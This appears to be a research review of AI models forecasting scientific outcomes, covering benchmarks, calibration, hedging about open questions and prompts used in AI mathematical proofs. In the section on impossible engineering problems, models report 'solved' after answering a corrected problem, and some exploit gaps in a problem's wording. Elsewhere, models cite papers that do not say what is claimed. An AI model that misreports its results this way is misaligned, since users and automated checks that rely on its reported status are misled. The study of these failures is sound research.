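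The strongest model in Wu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4, is now several generations old, and AI forecasting has improved a lot since. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare automated forecasters with professionals on questions that haven't been resolved yet. In mid-2025, the best automated team scored 20 points per question below the professionals. In summer 2026, the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on another benchmark, ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

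These results don't show how well the bots forecast science. The spring tournament's 297 questions included some on computing, mathematics and the natural sciences, but Metaculus didn't publish scores by subject. Many questions in such tournaments concern company results, elections and other events with a useful record of past cases. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for most questions but would have worked badly for famous open problems in late 2026. The leading bots come from other developers and may use different instructions.

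More capable models may not be better at forecasting scientific advances. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models made worse forecasts of fast-growing quantities with a risk of extreme outcomes. The number of open problems solved by AI in 2026 seems to be such a quantity.

Forecasts about AI and open mathematical problems have been wrong in both directions. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, 118 forecasters estimated how many solutions Epoch's list would show on May 1, 2026. They assigned a probability of about 63% to one or fewer, 29% to two and 8% to more. The answer was one or fewer, so they had assigned over a third of the probability to more progress than occurred. However, the result may have depended on Epoch's decision to remove a problem with an AI-generated solution in March. The page doesn't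 show how many of the forecasters were bots.

A few months later, forecasters erred in the other direction. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, but about one in twenty events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should still occur. Alexander considers the miss part of a yearly pattern of underestimating AI and points to a long list of other examples. That list is also a selected sample, because it includes only failures, and Alexander notes that some experts don't think forecasting AI is unusually problematic.

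A bot that matched the professionals on ordinary questions, such as "Will anyone settle this conjecture by 2028?", might still not answer the graph theorist's question well. The graph theorist is asking, "If I work on this conjecture with this model for a month, will we settle it?" This is a conditional question because it depends on a choice the graph theorist hasn't made. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that they expect performance on conditional questions to improve gradually, and they are building a benchmark to measure it.

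## Predictions of which research idea or method will work better

Machine learning papers contain answers to many conditional questions like the graph theorist's, because a paper that runs two methods on the same benchmark shows the result of each choice. Researchers have turned thousands of these comparisons into tests, and models trained on past results pick the better method about three-quarters of the time. These results are good evidence that models can rank methods but weak evidence about their calibration, because most failed attempts to beat the best existing method are never published.

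### Choosing between two published methods

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, 6,000 for training and 1,585 for testing. A pair might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. A judge reads descriptions of both ideas and predicts which will do better. The results for both ideas come from the same paper and cover at least three benchmarks, and the winner is the idea that did better on most of them.

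Their system combined a GPT-4.1 model trained further on past pairs with a tool that finds and summarises related papers. It got 77% of the test pairs right, compared with about 51% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training. Other models without the extra training, such as o3, scored about 51% or slightly higher.

The untrained models may have done slightly better than random guessing, which is how Wen and colleagues describe their scores. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and got credit only if it was right both times. Guessing independently each time would score 25% on average, and chance rises to 50% only if the guesser always picks the same idea in both orders.

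People also found the task hard. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs on language-processing topics, with five researchers judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (49%), and the system was right on 29 (64%). The difference could be due to chance, and each researcher spent only about nine minutes on a pair. But the best researcher on each topic, picked after the scores were known, still reached only 60%.

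Papers usually report that their own method won, so a judge could do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found about the same accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won.

The test most like a real research decision used 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models. Researchers in an earlier study had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline, the existing method it had to beat, and dropped the ties. The system picked the winner in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs, or 64%, but with so few pairs its true accuracy could plausibly be from 47% to 78%. They don't report how many of the new ideas beat their baselines. If 21 of the 33 lost to their baselines, always picking the baseline would have been just as accurate.

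*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas drawn from the leaderboards on Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their published scores. Here too, an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas were swapped. On 869 test pairs, training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20% to 77%. GPT-5, without that training, got 61%.

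On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the small model lost its lead, and both it and GPT-5 scored about 46%. Those pairs included close contests, which Mule and colleagues had left out of the main test. The two scores in each main-test pair differed by at least about 0.8 standard deviations of the scores on their leaderboard. The trained model got 71% of the closest of these pairs right and about 85% of the rest. A new method may well beat the old record by much less than 0.8 standard deviations, so the 77% accuracy on the main test probably overstates how accurately the model would predict whether a method will set a new record.

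Leaderboard scores are also a less reliable guide to which idea is better, because methods from different papers can differ in training data and settings as well as in the main idea. Wen and colleagues therefore compared only results from the same paper.

### What counts as the right answer

The 405 questions in *SciPredict* are harder because they ask what an experiment in physics, chemistry or biology found. About 40% are multiple choice, with three or four options. The rest ask for either a written answer, which another model marks against an expert's criteria, or a number, which must fall within a range that experts consider acceptable. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The weakest models barely beat the 10% to 13% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice questions and missing all the others.

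The experts were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. They rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the lowest-rated questions to about 80% on the highest, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. These ratings aren't probabilities, so the comparison only measures how well the experts and models ranked the questions. The models were more accurate on questions that the experts had rated as feasible, so the questions differed in ways that the models' own ratings didn't reflect.

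*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment about AI safety research, with a researcher's opinion as the right answer. Researchers scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The task is to say which proposal that researcher preferred.

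The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the two researchers agreed 83% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Most models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

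Part of the problem was the question that had prompted each proposal. Fable 5 agreed with the researcher on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That leaves the 18 pairs that answered the same question:

$$\frac{0.60\times92-0.69\times74}{18}\approx0.23$$

It was wrong about three times in four on those pairs. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

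A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A more basic limit is that a researcher may prefer a proposal because it matters more, even if it is less likely to work, so a low score on TASTE doesn't show that a model misjudges what will work.

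| Test | What the judge predicts | What settles it | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The better of two ideas | Most benchmarks in one paper | 77% | 49%, on 45 pairs |
| Mule and colleagues | The better of two ideas | Leaderboard score | 77% | Not tested |
| *SciPredict* | An experiment's result | The published result | 26% | About 20% |
| Baig and colleagues | The preferred proposal | One researcher's opinion | 60% | 77%, estimated |

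### When most ideas fail

A test in which judges pick the better of two ideas can't show whether a judge is too optimistic. Suppose one judge gives two ideas a 90% and an 80% chance of beating the best existing method, and another gives them 6% and 4%. Both pick the first idea, so they get the same score, although at least one of them must be badly miscalibrated.

A model can rank results well even when its predicted scores are inaccurate. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 read descriptions of benchmarks and predict GPT-4's or GPT-4o's scores on them. The predictions were off by about 15 points out of 100 on average, but when two parts of the same benchmark had different scores, GPT-5 ordered them correctly well over half the time.

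Unpublished failures make the difference between choosing and forecasting much larger. Suppose a lab tries 20 variations on a standard method and one of them beats it. The lab publishes only that one, so a dataset built from papers gains a single comparison, which the new method won, and omits the 19 failures. If ideas like these succeed 5% of the time, two ideas drawn at random will both fail in 90% of cases (0.95²), but a judge asked which is better will still pick one.

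Now suppose a lab has 1,000 new ideas, of which 50 would beat the best existing method, and asks a model which ones will. Assume the model is right 77% of the time on ideas that would succeed and also on ideas that would fail. It approves 38.5 of the 50 good ideas and 218.5 of the 950 bad ones, so the share of approved ideas that succeed is

$$\frac{0.77\times0.05}{0.77\times0.05+0.23\times0.95}=\frac{0.0385}{0.2570}=0.15$$

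The model's approval triples an idea's chance of success, from 5% to 15%. If the lab took the model's 77% accuracy as an approved idea's chance of success, its estimate would be 62 percentage points too high. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, since a model that rejected every idea would be 95% accurate.

Even 15% is generous for a model that scores 77% on pairs. Judging one idea alone is harder than judging a pair, because in a pair the judge knows that one idea has to win. Assume that the model gives each idea a score, that the scores of good and bad ideas follow bell curves of the same width, and that a good idea outscores a bad one 77% of the time (an AUROC of 0.77). With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, the model classifies only 70% of single ideas correctly. The lab can also set a stricter cut-off that lets through only 5% of the bad ideas:

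| Assumption | Good ideas approved, of 50 | Bad ideas approved, of 950 | Approved ideas that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% right on single ideas | 38.5 | 218.5 | 15% |
| 77% right on pairs, middle cut-off | 35 | 286 | 11% |
| 77% right on pairs, strict cut-off | 14 | 48 | 22% |

The strict cut-off doubles the success rate but loses 36 of the 50 good ideas.

The same ranking is more useful to a lab that has already decided how many ideas to test. If the lab with 20 variations, one of which works, can test only five, choosing at random gives it a 25% chance of including the one that works. Testing the five with the highest scores raises that chance to roughly 60%, under the same assumptions.

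Ranking has also helped in practice. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had a language model choose which of a research agent's candidate solutions to run. This raised the agent's average score on a set of machine learning tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the model could first run small pilot experiments.

Seeing results along the way may matter even more, because a researcher who can run a small experiment and adjust has less need for an accurate forecast at the start. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) let models design one experiment after another on eight research problems, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score.

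### Whether models expect too many good results

When a model judges one proposal at a time, it usually approves too many. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) reduced 1,099 machine learning conference submissions to proposals without results, then asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The models approved 92% of the proposals that the conference's reviewers had rated as sound, but also 74% of those rated as unsound. At these rates, if 5% of all proposals were sound, only about 6% of the approved ones would be.

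The reviewers had seen the full papers, so their ratings may reflect flaws that aren't visible in the proposals. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers called unsound.

Asking the models to be more cautious mostly changed which mistakes they made. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, the approval rate fell to 20% for unsound proposals and 36% for sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. A sound experiment can give a disappointing result, so approving too many proposals here doesn't necessarily mean expecting too many successes.

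*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes closest to measuring calibration with failures included. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments, 415 in total. For each experiment, the model set a threshold that the result had to pass and gave a probability that it would. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, including those the model had ranked last.

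The results passed 37% of the thresholds. The models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from using the pass rate on the other papers. Results varied between models, and the table compares each model with a constant forecast equal to its own pass rate, which nobody knew in advance:

| Model | Thresholds passed | Brier score | Constant forecast | Model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
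| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 | Too high |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 | Too high |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 | Too high |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 | Too high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 | Too low |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 | Too low |

The four models with the lowest pass rates were too optimistic, and the two with the highest were too pessimistic. This pattern fits forecasts that stay too close to the middle, which makes them too high for demanding tests and too low for easy ones. General optimism doesn't explain why two models were too pessimistic.

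Much of the difference in pass rates came from how the models set their thresholds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the result to clear the threshold even after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Among experiments that the auditing models judged sound, 22% of those with this requirement passed, compared with 45% of those without it. In one case, four proposals tested the same hypothesis and all four results supported it, but one failed because its threshold was eight points instead of five. The 37% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a new method beats the best existing one.

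A model that had designed an experiment was not measurably better at forecasting it than a fresh copy that saw only the paper and the five proposals. The models' rankings also helped little. Their first choice was the experiment that the auditing models rated most valuable in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment they had written down first did about as well.

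Other evidence suggests that models are too cautious about large effects. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested five models on predicting how much each of a set of ideas would change a score. All five underestimated large changes, and they were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. But even an unbiased forecaster would look too cautious if judged only on the largest results, much as the date forecasts in CUSP looked late because it included only advances that had arrived.

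A better test would have a model estimate the chance that each idea beats the best existing result, and would then run every idea. A prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) comes close by having a model predict the median gain of a proposed change over a reference system. If those medians are calibrated, about half the results should exceed them. Checking this would require running even the ideas with poor forecasts, and a lab trying to save computing time would normally skip those.

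## Experiments on what models say about open and impossible questions

Models' forecasts about research have been too high in some studies and too low in others. Training text could bias the forecasts in either direction, but no experiment has measured by how much.

### How training text could distort a judgment

Most writing about a famous open problem describes failure. Surveys list the methods that didn't work, specialists say the best-known bound is probably optimal, and nearly all of this writing predates the first AI systems that could prove new theorems. A model trained on it might rate a problem as hopeless because the writers did. A problem's reputation can also mislead people, as the mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Experts and students may spend less time on a problem known to be hard, so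 it stays unsolved and looks even harder.

The software engineer Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that models became able to solve long-standing problems before they had learned that they could. His main example is a Claude model that at first said the known attacks on the AES cipher were impossible to improve, and later improved one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of the model's reasons for giving up was that AES is "the most-studied block cipher in existence". Goedecke expects this pessimism to fade as reports of AI discoveries enter the training data.

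The case for corpus optimism starts from the failures that researchers don't publish. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. A model trained mostly on ordinary papers might predict that most experiments will work.

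Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to put a number on this. The "null result gap" is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that hold up. In psychology it comes to

$$0.92-0.36=0.56$$

Chauhan then estimates that an automated research system could more than double such a gap, because searching, writing and automated reviewing each favour positive results. But the multipliers for these three steps (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2) are loose extrapolations from other studies, and nobody has measured them in a working system. Chauhan also expects a much smaller gap in parts of mathematics. That seems right for famous conjectures, because people know they are still open even if nobody publishes the failed attempts.

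Scoring during training could cause overconfidence even if the corpus does not. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing always has a higher average score than saying "I don't know". If the model instead lost a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.90 points on average.

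All of these are hypotheses. Lee proposes a test in which models estimate the success of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from what was known when each trial began, but hasn't run it. The trials would need to have finished after the models' knowledge cutoffs, or a model might remember the results.

### When models hedge about open questions

A model can correctly judge that a question is open and still give a researcher the opposite impression. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 questions from highly rated papers accepted at a 2026 conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results, so the correct answer was always that nobody had studied the question.

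Each model answered every question twice, in separate sessions. In the first, a researcher about to start a project asked whether anyone had already studied the question. In the second, the model had to answer yes or no and give a probability, using the papers it had found for its first answer. Two AI models then sorted the first answers by whether they called the question studied, plainly called it open, or hedged.

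| System | Judged unstudied when asked yes or no | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

The ordinary answers usually conceded that the question was open, and rarely claimed that someone had already done the work, but they described related papers as having done most of it. For example, GPT-6 Sol was asked whether a model can use a few of a person's past decisions to predict what personal information that person will share. It answered "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The paper it cited covered other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. When asked for a yes or no, the same model answered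 that nobody had studied the question and put the chance of an earlier study at 30%.

Many of the hedges relied on false descriptions of papers, although a hedge could be more accurate than a plain no, since most new research overlaps with earlier work. Zyskind checked the citations of three models. They made 43 claims that a paper answered the question or missed it in only one important respect, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34.

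A model that always answered no would have scored 100% on the 40 questions, so Zyskind also tested a mixture of 32 studied and 68 open questions. The yes-or-no judgments were 89% to 99% accurate, with studied and open questions weighted equally. When the answering paper was available, the models' ordinary answers plainly stated that someone had already done the work 88% to 100% of the time.

### How a closely related paper changes the answer

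To find out what caused the hedging, Zyskind took questions that published papers had answered and made them open by changing one or two core parts, such as the method or the outcome. Each model answered once with the original paper and three others on the same topic, and again with the original paper replaced by another that shared only the topic.

Hedging fell from 61% of answers to 33%. The yes-or-no judgments were correct 97% of the time with the original paper and 91% without it. The closest paper therefore affected how the models described the question much more than whether they judged it open.

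Hedging fell by about 50 points for each of the three OpenAI systems. Among the Anthropic systems, it fell by only 12 points for Sonnet and 5 for Fable, and rose by 2 for Opus. The Anthropic systems remembered most of the papers that Zyskind had removed. Across all six systems, removing a paper reduced hedging by 47 points if the model didn't remember it and by only 14 if it did. The models hedged in 81% of answers that named the missing paper and in 17% of the others.

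More capable models also had larger gaps. Across 22 models given identical papers, the correlation between the gap and a public capability index was 0.81. This is partly due to how Zyskind defined the gap. A weak model that wrongly says open questions have been studied can't have a large gap, because its yes-or-no judgments are wrong too. But the share of answers that plainly called a question open also fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.75, so the stronger models were in fact less clear.

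The wording of the request also mattered. Of the phrasings tested, "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps, 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet. Asking models to grade novelty from 1 to 5 was even less useful for telling whether a question was open. On pairs of similar questions, one studied and one open, the models' estimates of the probability that an earlier study existed had an average AUROC of 0.84, while their novelty grades scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

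### Whether the hedging would mislead a researcher

Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and recommend what the researcher should do. The models recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work 84% of the time when an answer didn't plainly call the question open, and 23% of the time when it did. They recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. The most likely harm is therefore that a new project looks less original than it is, although human readers might react differently.

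The correction replaces the model's ordinary prose with a template that states the yes-or-no judgment, explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered according to the model's own check, and lists the other papers as related work. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. When all six systems read the same papers, the average rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to state their judgment first raised the average only to 63%, because the later paragraphs still made the question sound partly answered.

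A corrected answer can only be as accurate as the model's judgment of whether the question is open. In the test with shared papers, Fable judged 82% of the questions to be open, and it called the question open in exactly 82% of its corrected answers. The corrected answers also had mixed effects on AI readers. One pair recommended explaining the contribution about as often as before (49%, compared with 52%), while another pair's rate fell from 70% to 39%.

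Most of the questions concern machine learning, and AI models did nearly all the grading. The study also covers only whether a question is open, not whether anyone can answer it. Even the probabilities from an earlier study can't show whether the models were calibrated on the 40 questions, because Zyskind chose only questions whose answer was no. Those probabilities averaged 22% in the test with shared papers.

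### Impossible problems reported as solved

Models can also make the opposite mistake and report a solution where none exists. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and an impossible version that differed by a single value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads must lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading that puts that end 2.84 mm lower than before.

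Two independent calculations confirmed the answers to the valid versions and showed that the other versions described impossible situations. The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be faulty, but each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Reporting "cannot solve" or withholding an answer counted as a rejection.

Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they were given between them. The models pointed out the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they then answered a corrected problem and reported "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply could spot the substitution, but software that read only the status would accept the answer. Eight of the 12 failures involved the beam on the bed, where ignoring one bad gauge reading is a natural fix, so the pattern may be less common on other problems.

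Models that did well on valid problems didn't always reject impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16. But Opus 4.8 rejected only seven of the 30 impossible problems, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28. Claude Sonnet 5 often made the right check but drew the wrong conclusion from it. For example, it took the gauge reading as confirmation that the beam had stayed on the bed.

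Yang and Wang later retested four Claude models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" in one set of prompts and asking for the type of defect and a reason:

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
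| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Whether the new status helps depends on how common impossible problems are. If they make up half of all problems, it raises the share that Opus 4.8 handles correctly from 55% to 82%. If they make up only a tenth, that share falls:

$$0.9\times\tfrac{24}{30}+0.1\times\tfrac{9}{30}=0.75,\qquad 0.9\times\tfrac{19}{30}+0.1\times\tfrac{30}{30}=0.67$$

The retest also showed that these rates can be unstable. With the original wording, Opus 5 rejected only 12 of the 30 impossible problems, compared with 23, 26 and 29 in earlier runs, and its large lead over Opus 4.8 almost disappeared. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much between runs.

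Yang and Wang note that the results fit the idea that scoring only for accuracy teaches models to answer, but they didn't test it. On open problems, a model can "resolve" a conjecture by solving an easier or corrected version. In the geometry study by Khaitan and colleagues, two of the model's answers exploited gaps in the wording.

### Telling a model that a problem probably has no answer

Smaller models often invent an answer when a mathematics problem has none. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions with missing or contradictory information. For example, when asked how many licence plates have two different letters that must also be the same, Llama 3.1 8B gave 1,170 as the answer.

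Xiros and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it writes. They trained two simple classifiers on these activations, one to predict whether a problem was solvable and the other to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. For the licence plates, the first classifier correctly labelled the problem unsolvable, even though Llama went on to answer it. Across seven models, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.87 for the first classifier and 0.83 to 0.94 for the second.

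Two changes to the prompt made every model more likely to recognise unsolvable problems, and the models still rarely called solvable problems unsolvable. One change allowed "unsolvable" as an answer, and a stronger one added the sentence "It is highly likely that the problem is unsolvable." The warnings mainly changed what the models said. With the stronger prompt, Gemma 4 31B's activations changed on 55% of the unsolvable problems only in how they indicated the model would treat the problem. On 8%, they changed only in whether they indicated that the problem was solvable.

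A classifier can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses, so this doesn't prove that the models' answers were deceptive. When Xiros and colleagues shifted the activations of two Qwen models in the direction associated with unsolvable problems, the models became more likely to say that a problem had no answer. The same intervention had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) translated the problems into French and Greek and let models answer "unsolvable." Gemma and the Qwen models recognized unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they wrongly rejected more solvable ones in French and Greek than in English.

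Problems with missing or contradictory information are a poor stand-in for open conjectures, because a careful reader can find the contradiction in the licence-plate question in a few seconds, but nobody can tell by reading an open conjecture whether it has a short proof. A model that declines to try a conjecture may therefore be making a sensible choice or giving up too early.

### Giving the same problem different labels

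Some developers already write prompts as if the word "open" discourages models. *h1* (2026) describes a theorem prover whose instructions tell it not to consider whether a problem is "known", "open" or "hard" in its reasoning. The instructions cite George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. A prompt in *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) forbids the model from concluding that a problem is open and asks for a complete attempt, even if it may be wrong. A success with such a prompt doesn't show that the wording helped, since the model might have succeeded without it.

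The only direct test of the label is a small pilot. In *When Math Models Think a Problem Is Unsolved*, Sai (2026) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters the same 20 solvable problems under four descriptions: neutral, already solved, from a contest, or possibly open. The model answered 12 correctly with the neutral description and nine with the open one. Even if the result changed on only three problems, chance alone would make all three change in the same direction a quarter of the time.

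The difference also disappeared when Sai told the model to answer before explaining, and the model then got 11 right with either description. Much of the original gap probably came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The pilot therefore gives no good evidence that the label has a real effect, though it is too small to rule one out.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (Kulkarni, Chakraborty and Bagga, 2026) compared how a model handled one solved problem and one open problem. The two problems involve different mathematics, which could explain any difference in the answers as easily as whether the problem was solved or open.

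A better experiment would give a model the same open conjectures with and without a sentence saying that they are open, assigned at random. The conjectures in *OEIS Open* would suit this well. Most are obscure, so the model is less likely to know their status already, and Lean can check the results. The model would estimate its chance of success before each attempt, and every attempt would have the same budget and no web access. A separate group of attempts without the estimate would show whether making one affects the work.

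Suppose a model resolves 30% of such conjectures without the label. Detecting a fall to 20% would take about 290 attempts under each condition:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.3\times0.7+0.2\times0.8)}{(0.3-0.2)^2}\approx290$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At $50 an attempt, both conditions together would cost at most $29,000.

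The forecasts alone couldn't show whether the label causes a bias. Problems that people have failed to solve are harder on average, so it makes sense to lower an estimate on learning that a problem is open. The forecasts have to be compared with the results, as in these invented cases:

| Prompt and result | Average forecast | Resolved | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 50% | 30% | Too optimistic |
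| "Open", same effort | 15% | 30% | Too pessimistic |
| "Open", model gives up early | 15% | 15% | Calibrated, but half the solutions are lost |

In the last case the forecast looks perfect because the label caused the predicted outcome, so an experimenter who measured only calibration would miss the damage.

To truthfully label problems "solved", an experiment needs problems that someone solved after the model's knowledge cutoff. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) collects such problems and gives the model only the wording that was public before the solution. Its results also show that web access would ruin the experiment. AI agents solved up to 27 of 40 recently solved problems with web access, compared with between none and seven without it. When they had access, they nearly always fetched the published solution first.

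### Tracing an effect to training text

Even a large effect of the label wouldn't show that surveys of failed attempts had caused it. Developers train a model further after pretraining, and that stage could also teach it to hedge about new ideas or to avoid tasks that people call impossible.

Zyskind changed the papers in the prompt, Yang and Wang changed the status a model could report, and Sai changed the wording of the request, as did Xiros and colleagues. None of them changed the training data. Zyskind's finding about remembered papers comes closest to testing the effect of training data, since a model can remember a paper only if it learned about it in training. But the papers that models remember may also be better known or more closely related to the question. Anthropic did not run the model without encouragement for comparison, so the model's success on AES could also have come from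 the extra time.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues compared models with different training text. Versions of Llama trained further on French or Greek became more likely to call problems in that language unsolvable, including problems that had an answer. This suggests that further training can change how readily a model calls a problem unsolvable. However, the study varied only the language of the added text, not how it described unsolved problems.

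For a direct test, researchers would further train three copies of one open model: one on surveys of failed attempts and claims that known bounds are probably optimal, another on accounts of how people solved similar problems, and a third on ordinary mathematics. None of this text would mention the test problems. Each copy would then forecast its success on the same problems and attempt them. If the copy trained on failures made lower forecasts than the copy trained on ordinary mathematics but solved just as many problems, that would be evidence that such text makes models underestimate their own success. A model small enough to retrain cheaply would solve few open conjectures, so the test would probably have to use recent theorems whose proofs were not in its training data.

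## What was observed when models did real research

Nobody has run that training experiment, so the remaining evidence comes from models working on real problems. Accounts from 2026 include a full prompt, extracts from a model's reasoning, and the recollections of mathematicians who had tried the same problem. These accounts show that experts were sometimes wrong about what was true or what could be solved, but they show much less about whether the models were wrong, because almost nobody recorded a model's forecast before the model started work.

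### The prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, and the company published the full prompt. A graph is a set of points joined by edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected piece of the graph in two. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles, or closed loops of edges, that uses each edge exactly twice.

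In *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*, OpenAI told the model to assume that a complete proof exists. It told the model not to search the web to find out whether the problem was open, and not to answer that the problem was open. It also told the model to work for at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". The proof reportedly took less than one hour, though neither the prompt nor the paper gives a running time.

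Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was meant to make the model "actually put in the effort needed". The magazine reports that many mathematicians have seen models cite people's failed attempts as a reason not to look for a new proof, but it doesn't name the models or count the cases.

Citing past failures isn't necessarily a mistake. Failed attempts are evidence that a problem is hard, but how strong that evidence is depends on how much work people did. Sutherland thinks a reputation for difficulty reduces that work and so fulfils itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that known methods can prove some conjecture, and that, if they can, each year of serious work has a 2% chance of finding the proof. After *t* years of failed work, the chance that known methods are enough is

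$$\frac{0.98^t}{0.98^t+1}$$

This comes to 45% after ten years of work and 12% after a hundred. A conjecture open for five decades could have received either amount of work, depending on how many people have tried it. A model that assumed a century of work would be far too pessimistic about a problem most people had avoided.

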